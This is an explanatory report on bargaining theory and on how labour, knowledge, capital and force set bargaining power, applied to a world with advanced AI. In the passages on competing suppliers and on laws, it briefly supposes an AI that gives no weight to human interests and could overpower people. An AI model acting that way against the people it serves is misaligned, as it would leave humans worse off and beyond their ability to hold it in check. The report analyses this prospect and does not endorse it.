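# How labour, knowledge, capital and force determine bargaining power under advanced AI

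## What bargaining power is

A party has bargaining power when it can get good terms from others because they would do worse without its agreement. A union has it when the factory cannot run without its members, and a country has it when it mines a metal that its neighbours cannot get elsewhere. Since 1950, economists have had a mathematical theory of how two parties split a gain. Advanced AI gives a new reason to study bargaining power, because AI may supply much of what people now have to get from one another.

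*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) uses a house sale as a simple example of bargaining. The seller, Aruna, will take no less than £50,000, and the buyer, Mohan, will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so both want a sale, but every extra pound Aruna receives is a pound more that Mohan pays. The £20,000 between their limits is the surplus, and the price determines how they split it. Aruna has bargaining power because Mohan wants the house and cannot have it without her consent, and Mohan has bargaining power because Aruna wants his money. If an identical house next door were on sale for £52,000, Aruna would lose most of her bargaining power because Mohan would have no reason to pay her more than that.

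### Dominance, and getting what one wants

The word "power" also covers things that have little to do with bargaining. Zhu Di, who ruled China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance: other people backed down before him. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, as custom required. Yet he sent them home with gifts that were often worth more than theirs, so his rank did not get him good terms, at least if one counts in goods. (One could also say that he was buying the submission, and paying a high price for it.)

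Kevin Systrom, a founder of the photo-sharing app Instagram, had bargaining power when Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012. Instagram had 13 employees, so Systrom commanded almost nobody, but the owners had something that Facebook wanted and could not get without their consent. Money is the most portable form of bargaining power. Where many people trade many things, everything on sale has a price, so the amount of money a person has is a fairly good measure of how much they can get others to hand over.

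During a smallpox outbreak in 1774, the English dairy farmer Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a much milder disease, because he knew that milkmaids who had caught it from cows did not get smallpox. He did not need to command or pay anyone to get what he wanted. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year, about twenty years before Edward Jenner made the technique famous. The king could have paid almost any price for immunity, but nobody was selling it, and if someone had offered it, he could hardly have told it from the many fakes.

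People disagree about how much dominance will matter among very capable agents. Some see it as a crude habit that evolved to spare animals damaging fights, and expect cleverer agents to mostly trade instead. Others reply that dominance underlies defence, law, taxes and public spending, and that trade itself rests on these. The two sides partly mean different things by the word. Dominance as a ranking of who defers to whom may well fade, but it is hard to see how any society could do without dominance as the credible ability to make chosen people worse off. Even a state that only protected property and enforced contracts would need to be able to overpower a thief. This ability can also be turned into bargaining power, as in an armed robbery, and money can be turned back into it by buying guns. This report calls the ability force.

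### How two parties split a gain

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two people should expect from a bargain if both are fully rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and well informed about each other's wishes. He started from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and set conditions for a reasonable outcome. No other available deal should be better for both parties. If their positions are symmetrical, they should do equally well. Removing deals they would not have chosen anyway should not change the outcome. If the units used to measure each person's satisfaction also make no difference, the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

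Suppose Ada and Ben can divide £100 if they agree, and that each values money in simple proportion to the amount. If they fail to agree, Ada has £40 and Ben has £10. Writing *a* and *b* for their shares, Nash's solution maximises

(*a* − 40) × (*b* − 10), with *a* + *b* = 100.

Suppose Ada and Ben can share £100 if they agree, but would otherwise have £40 and £10 respectively. Agreement gives them an extra £50 to divide. The split that maximises the product of their gains gives each of them £25 of it, because two numbers that add up to 50 have their largest product when they are equal (25 × 25 is 625, while 30 × 20 is only 600). Ada therefore gets £65 and Ben gets £35. If Ada would instead have £80 without an agreement and Ben would have nothing, agreement adds only £20. Each gains £10, so Ada gets £90 and Ben gets £10.

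Ada and Ben gain equally from the deal in both cases, so all of the inequality comes from what each would have got without it. Ada's payoff also equals half the total plus half the gap between the disagreement payoffs, which is 50 + 15 in the first case and 50 + 40 in the second. She therefore gains 50p whether her own disagreement payoff rises by a pound or Ben's falls by a pound.

Equal gains depend on money, which lets people shift value between them without loss. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have nine belongings to barter. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, and on the scales Nash assigned them, Bill gains 12 and Jack 5. The ball changes hands even though Bill values it at 2 and Jack at only 1, because it gives Jack a little more without taking much from Bill. If the two had money and the numbers were prices, Bill would keep the ball and pay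 Jack 5, and each would gain 9.

### Patience and speed

Few real bargainers are evenly matched. The asymmetric version of Nash's solution gives one party's gain more weight than the other's:

(*a* − 40)^*p* × (*b* − 10)^(1 − *p*).

When the parties divide money, *p* is Ada's share of the gain. If *p* is 0.8, she takes £40 of the £50 gain and ends up with £80, while Ben ends up with £20.

The best-known explanation of such a weight is a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, which *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out in detail. Two people take turns making offers, and each values a deal less the later it comes. If the pause between offers is very short, Ada's share of the gain equals Ben's discount rate divided by the sum of their rates. So if a month's delay reduces the value of Ada's gain by 1 per cent and Ben's by 4 per cent, she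 gets four-fifths. They settle at once, on terms that favour whoever would lose less by waiting.

Both impatience and the risk that talks break down can push people to settle. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared these pressures in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* and found that each leads to Nash's solution as the pressure becomes very small. When fear of a breakdown matters much more than impatience, the two sides' bargaining weights are nearly equal, which is close to the situation Nash had in mind.

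Bargainers can often make themselves more patient by saving up reserves in advance. Muthoo's examples are a union that builds up a strike fund and an employer that stockpiles goods, as Britain's Coal Board did under Margaret Thatcher when it put aside a year's worth of coal before a confrontation with the miners. Poverty makes people less patient. Someone long out of work may take almost any wage, and an employer who knows this can keep most of the gain from hiring them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between humans and AI with a weight *p* that represents patience, speed of action and the ability to commit oneself. Commitment is the riskiest of the three to use. A government that promises its voters to concede nothing may get better terms in a trade negotiation, but if the other government has made the same promise, there may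 be no deal.

### When a better offer elsewhere matters

An outside option is the best deal a party can get by leaving this bargain for another. In alternating-offers models, it affects the outcome only when it is better than the deal on the table. Economists who modelled wage talks commonly treated it instead as the disagreement point.

If Aruna and Mohan are equally patient, they settle on £60,000. Suppose another buyer now makes Aruna a firm offer of £55,000. She can threaten to take it, but Mohan knows that she would rather have £60,000, so the price stays the same. (If the £55,000 had been her disagreement point, the price would have risen to £62,500.) If the other buyer offers £64,000 instead, her threat is credible. Mohan has to match the offer but has no reason to exceed it, so the house sells for £64,000. An outside option therefore sets a minimum on what a party gets.

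*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two ways of predicting a deal with real bargainers, and the floor rule did well against the conventional method. The rule depends on how people negotiate. In the standard model, a party must hear one more offer before leaving, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Over the telephone, however, a seller can name a price, call it final and hang up. Models that allow this have several possible outcomes, including some in which the buyer believes the threat and some in which the buyer ignores it.

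The disagreement point includes what a party receives while the talks are deadlocked. Aruna keeps living in her house for as long as she and Mohan disagree, and the more she enjoys it, the higher the price she can hold out for, whether or not anyone else wants to buy. A strike fund or a firm's stock of finished goods counts in the same way.

### Threats

Nash's 1950 theory covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other without consent, which excludes many bargains. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases in which threats play a role. Each party first declares what it will do if they don't reach an agreement, and these declarations fix the disagreement point. The two then bargain from that point as in the 1950 theory.

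A threat increases a person's share when carrying it out would hurt the other side more than it hurts them. Suppose Ada and Ben would again get £40 and £10 without a deal, but Ada can now destroy Ben's £10 at a cost to herself of £4. If she commits to doing this if they fail to agree, the disagreement point moves to £36 and nothing, and the split moves from 65–35 to 68–32. She gains £3 without destroying anything. If destroying Ben's £10 would cost her £12 instead, the disagreement point would be £28 and nothing, and her share would fall to £64, so she would do better not to make the threat.

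*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) applies this reasoning to "spoilers", people whose position is valuable because of the losses they can inflict. In one example, a large number of people can produce nothing until a regulator approves. The regulator contributes almost nothing to output, yet the position is worth about a quarter of what the others produce. If blocking approval for no good reason carries an expected penalty equal to half of the lost output, the position is worth only about 6 per cent of what they produce. A second regulator who could grant the same approval would also cut the value sharply. So laws that penalise threats change who gets what, even in years when nobody carries one out.

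All of this requires the threat to be binding. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, doubted that people can often bind themselves in this way. If they can't, the other side will dismiss any threat that would be foolish to carry out. Ada's threat is one of these, because once talks have failed, destroying Ben's £10 costs her £4 and gains her nothing. To make it credible, she needs a reputation to protect or a mechanism that carries out the threat without a further decision from her.

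### Worse off than if they had never met

A party can lose from a bargain it freely accepts if the other party can threaten it. This cannot happen in Nash's 1950 setting, where neither party can harm the other, so each can fall back on what it would have had alone and will refuse anything less. Mohseni separates the disagreement point, which is what a party gets if bargaining fails, from the no-interaction baseline, which is how well off it would be if the other party did not exist. When threats are possible, the baseline can be higher than the disagreement point.

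The earlier numbers illustrate this. Suppose Ada would have £50 on her own and Ben £30, and they can make £100 by working together. If neither can harm the other, they divide the extra £20 equally and end up with £60 and £40, so each is £10 better off than they would be alone. Now suppose Ada can take everything Ben has, at no cost to herself. If talks fail, she has £80 and he has nothing, so dividing the extra £20 equally gives the 90–10 split. Ben accepts because £10 is better than nothing. Ada never uses force and nothing is wasted, but Ben ends up with £20 less than he would have had if Ada had never existed.

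A deal can therefore be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to everyone in it, and still be a loss for one side. Ben's consent shows only that the deal beats his alternative, which is so bad because of Ada's strength. The stronger side can also cause a loss without violence. Mohseni points out that a rich newcomer who outbids the locals for land, energy and materials can leave them with less than they had before, whether or not the two sides reach an agreement. If the stronger side can get what it wants without taking anything the weaker side has, the weaker side keeps its baseline as its disagreement payoff, so it will accept no deal that leaves it worse off than that. How far this describes humans and AI systems depends on what those systems will want and what they will still need from people.

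None of this makes the baseline a standard of fairness. Ben might reasonably complain about a split that left him with £31.

### Labour, knowledge, capital and force

Most of what people can offer or threaten in a bargain is labour, knowledge, capital or force. Labour is human physical and mental effort, such as a restaurant cook's eight hours at the stove. Knowledge is the information and skill needed to produce things, make decisions or judge results, such as the cook's ability to tell that fish has gone off. It can be held in people's heads, in stored data, or in the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Capital means produced assets such as factories, chips and robots, together with the money that buys them. The restaurant's capital includes its oven and the loan that paid for it. Land and raw materials are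 not produced, so they are named separately. Force is the ability to seize, destroy, compel or defend, as when a bailiff changes the locks on a restaurant that is six months behind on its rent.

The cook (labour), the lender (capital) and the supplier of a secret recipe (knowledge) get their terms mainly because they can withhold something. The bailiff's employer (force) gets terms by being able to make the owner worse off. The police might stop someone from doing the same illegally, which keeps the owner's disagreement point, the outcome if no deal is reached, from falling. The four categories overlap in practice. A surgeon supplies labour and knowledge at once, and a robot that chops onions is capital doing what used to be labour.

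Advanced AI matters for that last kind of overlap. Advanced AI means AI able to do most or all of the work that humans are paid for. The definition covers what the systems can do, not who owns them, how many there are or what goals they have. AI that meets it may still depend on humans. According to Mohseni, that dependence would end if AI could do all the work humans do and robots could build and supply the computing on which AI runs. Before that point, an employer, a government or an AI system may become able to bypass people whose consent it used to need, by replacing what they supply, doing without it, or taking it.

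## When an actor cannot be bypassed

A restaurant owner who thinks the cook is asking for too much money can act without the cook's consent by hiring a replacement from an agency, serving cold food without a cook, or forcing the cook to work. Each option has drawbacks, and the most the cook can get is what the owner would pay to avoid them.

Suppose the restaurant makes £1,500 a week with a cook, before paying the cook, and £500 without one. Doing without therefore costs the owner £1,000. An equally good agency cook charges £700. Forcing the cook to work would mean prison, which is far worse than paying either sum. The owner will then pay the cook at most £700, because beyond that the agency is cheaper. In general,

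most a supplier can get = the lowest of the costs of replacing, doing without and taking.

If the agency cuts its price to £200, the ceiling falls to £200, even though diners want hot food as much as before. If the agency closes, the ceiling rises to £1,000. In a country where the owner could force the cook to work by spending £100 a week on food and guards, the ceiling would be £100. How close the cook gets to the ceiling depends on patience, threats and what the cook could earn elsewhere.

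An actor has bargaining power only if it meets three conditions. Others must need what it supplies, or they will do without it. The actor must be hard to replace. It must also be able to withhold what it supplies, or others will take it. Great strength in two of these conditions does not make up for weakness in the third, because the other side needs only one way to bypass the actor.

### Power as the other side's dependence

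The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, combined need and replaceability in a single relation. B depends on A more, the more B wants something that A controls, and less, the more easily B can get it elsewhere, counting what the alternatives cost. A's power over B is equal to B's dependence on A:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

Each party in a relationship has power over the other, and the one that is less dependent has the advantage. Calling someone powerful therefore means little without saying over whom. For example, a cook may be irreplaceable at one restaurant but just one of forty applicants at another.

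Emerson gives the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. A third child moves in and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson expected A to start getting their own way more often, although B is as good a playmate as before. B can respond by losing interest in playing, by finding other friends, by making A value B's company more, for example through praise, which takes little effort and often works, or by teaming up with the newcomer so that A must deal with both or neither. The first two responses reduce B's dependence on A, and the last two increase A's dependence on B.

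The theory predicts whether an actor's power will rise or fall, but not by how much. Emerson reported two experiments in support of it, in which people conformed more to a group when they cared more about it, and less when other groups accepted them. These results fit the theory, but conforming to a group is quite different from negotiating a wage.

### Enslaved workers

In the 1850s cotton made up about half of US exports by value, and enslaved people grew most of it. Landowners needed their labour and paid high prices for it, but the money went to slave traders and other owners. Marshall reasoned in *Principles of Economics* (first published in 1890) that if employers raised free workers on the same principles as "a machine, a horse, or a slave", the workers would earn little more than the cost of producing and maintaining them. Even that maintenance ends when the labour is no longer needed.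 Mohseni points out that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

Slavery is an imperfect test of the ability to withhold labour, because an owner could also replace any one enslaved person by buying another. Enslaved people could not all have been replaced, but this gave them little bargaining power while overseers and patrols could suppress resisters one at a time.

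The owners' control was also incomplete. Enslaved people worked slowly, feigned illness and ran away, and some owners offered garden plots or small payments to get better work. Force is better at extracting visible effort, such as digging, than care or judgement. Sugar planters in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, needed enslaved people just as much in 1790 as in August 1791, when enslaved people there rose together. By early 1794 France had abolished slavery.

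### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

American air traffic controllers withheld their labour in 1981. That June their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), reached a deal with the government that would have raised pay by as much as 11 per cent. The members rejected it and went on strike on 3 August. About 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, a study by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates air accidents.

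Federal law barred government employees from striking. President Ronald Reagan had led a strike as head of the actors' union. In a speech quoted by Robert (2016) in *On This Day*, Reagan said he respected the right of private-sector workers to strike but argued that government was different. Two days later he dismissed the air traffic controllers who were still on strike and banned the government from rehiring them.

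Officials and airlines had written detailed plans for an air traffic controllers' strike long before it happened, according to the ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers filled in, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*. With roughly half as many people as had walked out, the system could handle 75 to 83 per cent of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike.

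The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employed the controllers, partly replaced the strikers and partly did without them. Airlines flew less, and the agency managed with a smaller workforce. According to Congress's auditors at the GAO, the FAA had believed before the strike that it had more controllers than it needed.

Even so, breaking the strike left the FAA short of fully qualified controllers for years and may have made the system less safe. The NTSB concluded in 1981 that the FAA had kept the system running without compromising its basic procedures, but a consultant to the GAO judged in 1986 that the system was less safe than before the strike. The GAO recommended restricting traffic until the FAA had enough fully qualified staff. GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) reported that there were still fewer controllers than before the strike, and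 that they were handling considerably more traffic. In 1990 the FAA had 10,800 fully qualified controllers, about 2,400 fewer than before the strike, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety*.

The strikers could cause all this harm, and the government accepted it, perhaps more readily because much of it fell on passengers, airlines and the remaining controllers. The government could do without these 11,400 controllers, but air traffic control was as important as ever, and many of the new recruits later formed a union of their own.

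### The glove game

Emerson asked whether people value a physicist above a plumber because physics matters more or because physicists are harder to replace, and suspected that scarcity has the most influence on such rankings. *Applied cooperative game theory* (Wiese, 2010) works through a standard example that separates the two explanations.

Ruth owns one right glove. Liam and Lena own one left glove each. A pair sells for £6 and a single glove is worthless. Left gloves are essential, because the group would lose £6 without them. But if only Liam leaves, Ruth and Lena can still make a pair. Liam's marginal contribution, the amount by which the group's output falls when he leaves, is therefore zero. Lena's is also zero, and Ruth's is £6.

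But Liam would matter if Lena had not turned up. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, accounts for this. To calculate it, we imagine the three entering a room one at a time, in every possible order, and pay each person whatever their arrival adds. Arrivals add nothing until someone completes a pair, and that person gets the £6.

| Order of arrival | Who completes the pair |
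|---|---|
| Ruth, Liam, Lena | Liam |
| Ruth, Lena, Liam | Lena |
| Liam, Ruth, Lena | Ruth |
| Lena, Ruth, Liam | Ruth |
| Liam, Lena, Ruth | Ruth |
| Lena, Liam, Ruth | Ruth |

Ruth completes the pair in four of the six orders, and Liam and Lena in one each. On average, Ruth gets 2/3 of the value, or £4, and Liam and Lena each get 1/6, or £1. Shapley showed that this is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: it shares out all the value, treats interchangeable people alike, gives nothing to anyone who never adds value, and gives each person the same total whether people settle two games separately or as one.

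The core is a harsher test. A division is in the core if no group of people could do better by leaving and dealing only with one another. Giving Ruth £4 and Liam and Lena £1 each fails, because Ruth and Lena get £5 between them and could make £6 without Liam. They could do better without him whenever he gets anything, and Ruth and Liam could do better without Lena whenever she does. The only division in the core therefore gives Ruth £6 and the others nothing.

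The core fits a market in which Liam and Lena can undercut each other until they have nothing left to concede. The Shapley value is a better guide when nobody knows who will turn up, or when something limits the undercutting. The core can change abruptly. With 100 right gloves and 101 left ones, the owners of right gloves get everything, but if two left gloves were lost, the owners of left gloves would get everything instead. Shapley values change more gradually. With three right gloves and four left ones, each owner of a right glove gets about 64 per cent of the value of a pair.

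Suppose that Liam and Lena agree to bargain as one. Neither they nor Ruth can make a pair without the other side, so each side arrives last in half of the orders and gets £3. Liam and Lena's joint Shapley value therefore rises from £2 to £3. The core, which previously gave them nothing, now allows any split of the £6. They gain because Ruth can no longer turn to one of them when the other asks for more, even though their gloves are no more useful than before.

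If Ruth instead acquires a machine that makes left gloves for nothing, she can produce a pair alone. Liam and Lena then get nothing by either method, whether or not they are united, even though a pair still requires a left glove. If the machine needs £2 of materials for each glove, Ruth can make £4 without them, so together they can get at most £2. An agreement between Liam and Lena ends the competition between them but does nothing about competition from the machine. (If somebody else owned the machine and could refuse to let Ruth use it, she would have to bargain with that person instead.)

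### Competing suppliers

Mohseni proves a more general version of what happens to Liam and Lena, with an AI as the buyer. The AI gives no weight to human interests and needs an input that any of several identical groups of people can supply. Each group names the payoff it wants, and the AI buys from the group that asks for the least.

Suppose each group would have £100 if it made no deal. If one group asks for £150, another can win the sale by asking for £140, and a rival can then ask for £130. The undercutting stops only at £100, so every group, including the one that makes the sale, ends up with its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on the input. If each group had £200 before the AI existed, they are all worse off. When the groups have different disagreement payoffs, the winner gets no more than the second-lowest of those payoffs.

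The proof assumes that one group can meet the whole demand. If the AI needed everything that all the groups could supply, it could not threaten to leave any of them out. For example, in Shapley's calculation, two owners of right gloves and two owners of left gloves split the value evenly. The result therefore applies to inputs with spare capacity, which may include much of human labour if AI takes over part of the work.

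Suppliers can escape the trap if they control the input jointly. The input then becomes a chokepoint, meaning that others need it and only one actor or united group can supply it. AI chips are a much-discussed candidate, but any bargaining power they confer goes to whoever controls them, not to humanity at large.

Uniting is hard because each member can gain by abandoning the group. If Liam and Lena are holding out for £3 between them, Ruth can offer Lena £2 to sell alone, which is more than the £1.50 Lena would get from an equal split. PATCO's leaders thought their strike could succeed if every member took part, according to UTA Libraries, but about a third of the controllers did not walk out.

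### When a group of workers can raise its pay

Employers can usually vary how much of each kind of labour they use, whereas gloves are needed in fixed proportions. A group of workers that pushes up its wage may therefore lose jobs, and Marshall used the example of a plasterers' strike to examine how many. The most a builder can offer the plasterers for each house is its price minus the cost of everything else in it. If a strike slows building, so that new houses fetch £210,000, and the rest of the work and materials costs £195,000, the builder can pay up to £15,000 a house for plastering.

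Marshall gave four conditions under which the pay of such a group could rise a great deal:

- Builders have no good substitute for plasterers at a moderate price.
- Buyers will pay much more for a house rather than go without.
- Plastering is only a small part of the cost of a house, so even a 50 per cent rise in plasterers' wages hardly affects the price.
- Other suppliers accept much less when building slows. Bricklayers who cannot find other work may take a pay cut, which leaves more money for the plasterers.

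Under the last condition, the plasterers gain partly at the bricklayers' expense. Marshall wrote of the "tyranny" that one input might exercise over the others, but he expected substitution to limit it. Builders could hire people from outside the trade, and buyers could choose to use less plaster.

The economist John Hicks turned these conditions into a formula in 1932. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give a simple version for the case in which employers can buy as much of the other inputs as they like at a fixed price. Rearranged slightly, it is

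*E* = (1 − *k*) × *s* + *k* × *d*.

Here *E* is the percentage fall in labour hired when its wage rises by 1 per cent, and *k* is that labour's share of total cost. The letter *s* measures how readily employers switch to other inputs, and *d* measures how readily customers stop buying the product. *E* is an average of the employers' response, *s*, and the customers' response, *d*, with weight *k* on *d*.

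The formula corrects Marshall's condition about small cost shares. A small share protects workers only if customers can give up the product more easily than employers can replace the workers. *The Importance of Being Unimportant* (Peirson, 1988) set out to explain this point. Suppose employers find it hard to switch (*s* = 0.2) and customers respond moderately (*d* = 1). If plasterers account for 5 per cent of costs, *E* is 0.24, so they lose about 2.4 per cent of their work when their pay rises by 10 per cent. At 50 per cent of costs they would lose about 6 per cent, so a small share helps them, as Marshall expected. Now suppose a good machine is available (*s* = 2) and customers will not readily give up the product (*d* = 0.5). After the same pay rise, a trade that accounts for 5 per cent of costs loses about 19 per cent of its work, while one that accounts for half loses only about 12.5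 per cent.

Chirinko and Mallick add that even the condition about substitutes can fail, because the ease of substitution also affects the cost share. But if two trades have the same cost share today, the one employers can replace more easily still loses more work when its pay rises.

All of this applies only to workers who act together and are free to refuse. A single plasterer who asks for 10 per cent more than the others will probably lose the job, however well the trade as a whole meets Marshall's conditions. A low *E* does not help workers whose employer can force them to work.

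### Votes, norms and law

Many people get good terms although no employer or army needs them. Retired people draw pensions, and a tenant can stop an unlawful eviction even if the landlord could find a replacement tomorrow. Votes, norms and laws may therefore seem to give power to people who do not meet the three conditions.

Votes give people bargaining power partly by making them necessary. A politician cannot take office without votes and cannot lawfully buy or seize them. One pensioner's vote rarely changes a result, but pensioners who vote as a bloc can be as hard to bypass as a union. Votes give this power only while someone counts them and losing incumbents leave office.

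Laws make each kind of bypass harder or easier. Property law makes it harder to take a house from its owner. Licensing rules stop a hospital from replacing its surgeons with cheaper amateurs, and a building code that required plastered walls would stop builders from doing without plasterers. Laws can also remove bargaining power from people whose work is essential. American slave codes helped owners take labour, and the ban on federal strikes helped Reagan dismiss the striking air traffic controllers. A new law can therefore quickly change a person's bargaining power without changing how useful the person is.

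But somebody has to uphold the law. Emerson regarded norms and authority as the work of coalitions. In one of his examples, a dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean orders the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the same colleagues side with the lecturer. The dean may be able to replace one lecturer easily, but not the whole faculty. On this view, people with little bargaining power of their own can gain it through the support of others who have more.

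Mohseni similarly argues that laws meant to protect humans from a much stronger AI might work by making the AI incur losses in a conflict, but only while those losses stay large compared with what it can produce. Otherwise, the laws' effect depends on whether the enforcer cares about humans or the AI has a built-in constraint.

The objection is right that people can do well without being useful to anyone. Judges and police officers often enforce rights because they believe in them, and they may keep doing so for people who can offer them nothing. Whether such rights outlast the need for the people who hold them is a historical question, which we cannot answer from the three conditions alone. Parents feed a baby for years without thinking about what it could withhold, so the baby is treated very well although it has almost no bargaining power in the sense used here. If the parents stopped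 caring, the baby would have to rely on relatives, neighbours or the state.

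## Labour, and what happens when AI can do the work

The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed between a third and a half of the population. Landlords had too few people to bring in the harvest and began to outbid one another for workers. Parliament tried to stop this with the Statute of Labourers (1351), which ordered people to work for what they had earned before the plague. Officials fined thousands who took more, but pay still rose. By the middle of the fifteenth century a labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague, and by 1500 serfdom, which had tied many villagers to a lord's land, had almost disappeared from England.

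Workers were also scarce in eastern Europe, but lords there tightened serfdom. Poland sharply limited peasants' right to leave their villages in 1496, and in 1649 Russia let lords recover runaways however long ago they had fled. These laws came a century or more after the plague, and lords had other motives too, such as selling grain to western Europe, so comparing east and west does not isolate the effect of scarcity. But the comparison does suggest that scarcity alone is not enough to get workers good terms.

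### Why scarcity can lead to coercion

The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two of them can. Where good land is free for the taking, peasants can farm for themselves, so nobody will work for a landlord for less than they could grow alone, which leaves the landlord with nothing to live on. Russia's conquests in the sixteenth century opened up a great deal of land, and the state wanted its cavalrymen to live off estates, so it barred the peasants from leaving the land.

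Domar knew that this reasoning predicted a return to serfdom in England after the plague, and that it hadn't happened. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) built a model that allows for both outcomes. An employer pays a worker a reward when the work succeeds. The employer can also spend money on force, which makes refusal more painful and so lowers the reward the worker will accept. Suppose force lowers it by £10. If the work succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the employer saves £6 on average. If the worker tries harder and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the employer saves £9. So the more effort employers want, the more they gain from force.

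Labour scarcity then has two opposing effects on the use of force. With fewer workers there is less grain, so its price rises and lords want more effort from each worker, which makes force more attractive. But scarcity also improves what workers can get elsewhere. Lords must then offer more for each success, so they settle for less effort and gain less from force. The model does not determine which effect is larger in general. An English villager could often run away to a town, or to another lord who needed workers and would take him without questions. In much of eastern Europe, towns were weaker and the state helped lords bring back workers who fled.

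### Why the cost of compute limits wages

Advanced AI would end the scarcity of labour, because copying a program is far quicker than raising a worker. Suppose AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work with 10 units of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity on which AI runs), and each unit rents for £2. No employer will then pay a bookkeeper more than £20 an hour. If a better program needs only 4 units, the limit falls to £8, and if compute then drops to 50p a unit, it falls to £2.

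The same reasoning explains what keeps wages up. If the limit is £20 and the bookkeeper asks for £15, employers will prefer the bookkeeper and use the compute for something else. Competition among employers will then push the wage towards £20. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) worked out what follows for a whole economy if AI can do all work, given enough compute, and the supply of compute keeps growing.

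Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Producing energy is bottleneck work, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. If only people did a bottleneck task, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until using compute for the task became worthwhile. AI therefore ends up doing at least part of every bottleneck task, and people who still do such work earn the value of the compute they save. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but people doing it earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise AI would take over the work.

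When all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

output = *A* × (compute + compute that human work saves),

where *A* is what one unit of compute can produce. Suppose *A* is £1 an hour and there are 100 workers, each of whom saves 20 units.

| Units of compute | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £3,000 | £20 | 67% |
| 10,000 | £12,000 | £20 | 17% |
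| 1,000,000 | £1,002,000 | £20 | 0.2% |

Wages stay at £20 because a unit of compute is worth the same amount of goods however many units there are. This holds only if nothing else, such as land, runs short.

Wages need not fall steadily as AI becomes able to do all work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled an economy in which AI takes over simple tasks first and harder ones later. Each step crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers their pay, but investment in machines makes the work that only people can do more valuable. Wages can therefore rise for years and then collapse when AI can do the last tasks, or earlier if automation proceeds faster than investment. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. In Restrepo's model, the last step is gradual if compute is scarce and sudden if compute is plentiful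 and only better software is missing. A decade of rising wages would therefore not rule out a later collapse.

### Wages, labour's share and bargaining power

In the example, the wage never changes, while labour's share of income falls from two-thirds to almost nothing. The effect of a strike changes differently from both. In an economy where nothing runs without people, a general strike would stop all output, even if workers normally receive only 60 per cent of income. With a million units of compute, a strike by all 100 workers would reduce output by 0.2 per cent.

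Workers would also gain nothing by uniting, unlike the owners of left gloves in the glove game. Restrepo writes, "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." The loss from a hundred workers leaving together would be exactly a hundred times the loss from one leaving.

Pay can also fall while everyone keeps their job. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but help larger teams work well. Before AI arrives, the coders and writers earn 4.15 each and the coordinators 2.41, where 1 is the cost of running one copy of the AI. Firms then get an AI that matches the average person working alone. Teams of complementary people are still more productive than teams of AI copies, and all fourteen people stay in work. But AI firms expand supply until the price of output falls to their costs,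 and wages drop to 2.90 for coders and writers and 1.30 for coordinators. If the AI becomes better than everyone at coding and writing, but no better at coordinating, coders and writers earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48. Anyone who stopped working would have 0.25. The paper presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast.

Labour's share of income could stay high even if strikes lost most of their force. Today, lorry drivers on modest wages could empty the shops within days by striking together. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, an essay mainly about political rights, imagines people finding well-paid work as podcasters, personal chefs and fitness instructors while AI runs the factories and drives the lorries. If all the podcasters went on strike, the factories and lorries would keep running. A podcaster with devoted listeners could still use that bargaining power to charge them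 more, but would have none over whoever owned the power stations.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists expect people to keep earning a living even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a server can do 40 audits or write 8 lesson plans in an hour, while Priya, a teacher, can do 1 audit or write 2 lesson plans. The server could do 5 audits in the time it takes to write one lesson plan, whereas Priya could do only half an audit in the time she takes to write one. Total output is therefore higher if Priya writes lesson plans and the server does audits. If an audit sells for £10, using the server to write a lesson plan means losing £50 of audits, so Priya can charge almost £50 for each of hers and earn nearly £100 an hour.

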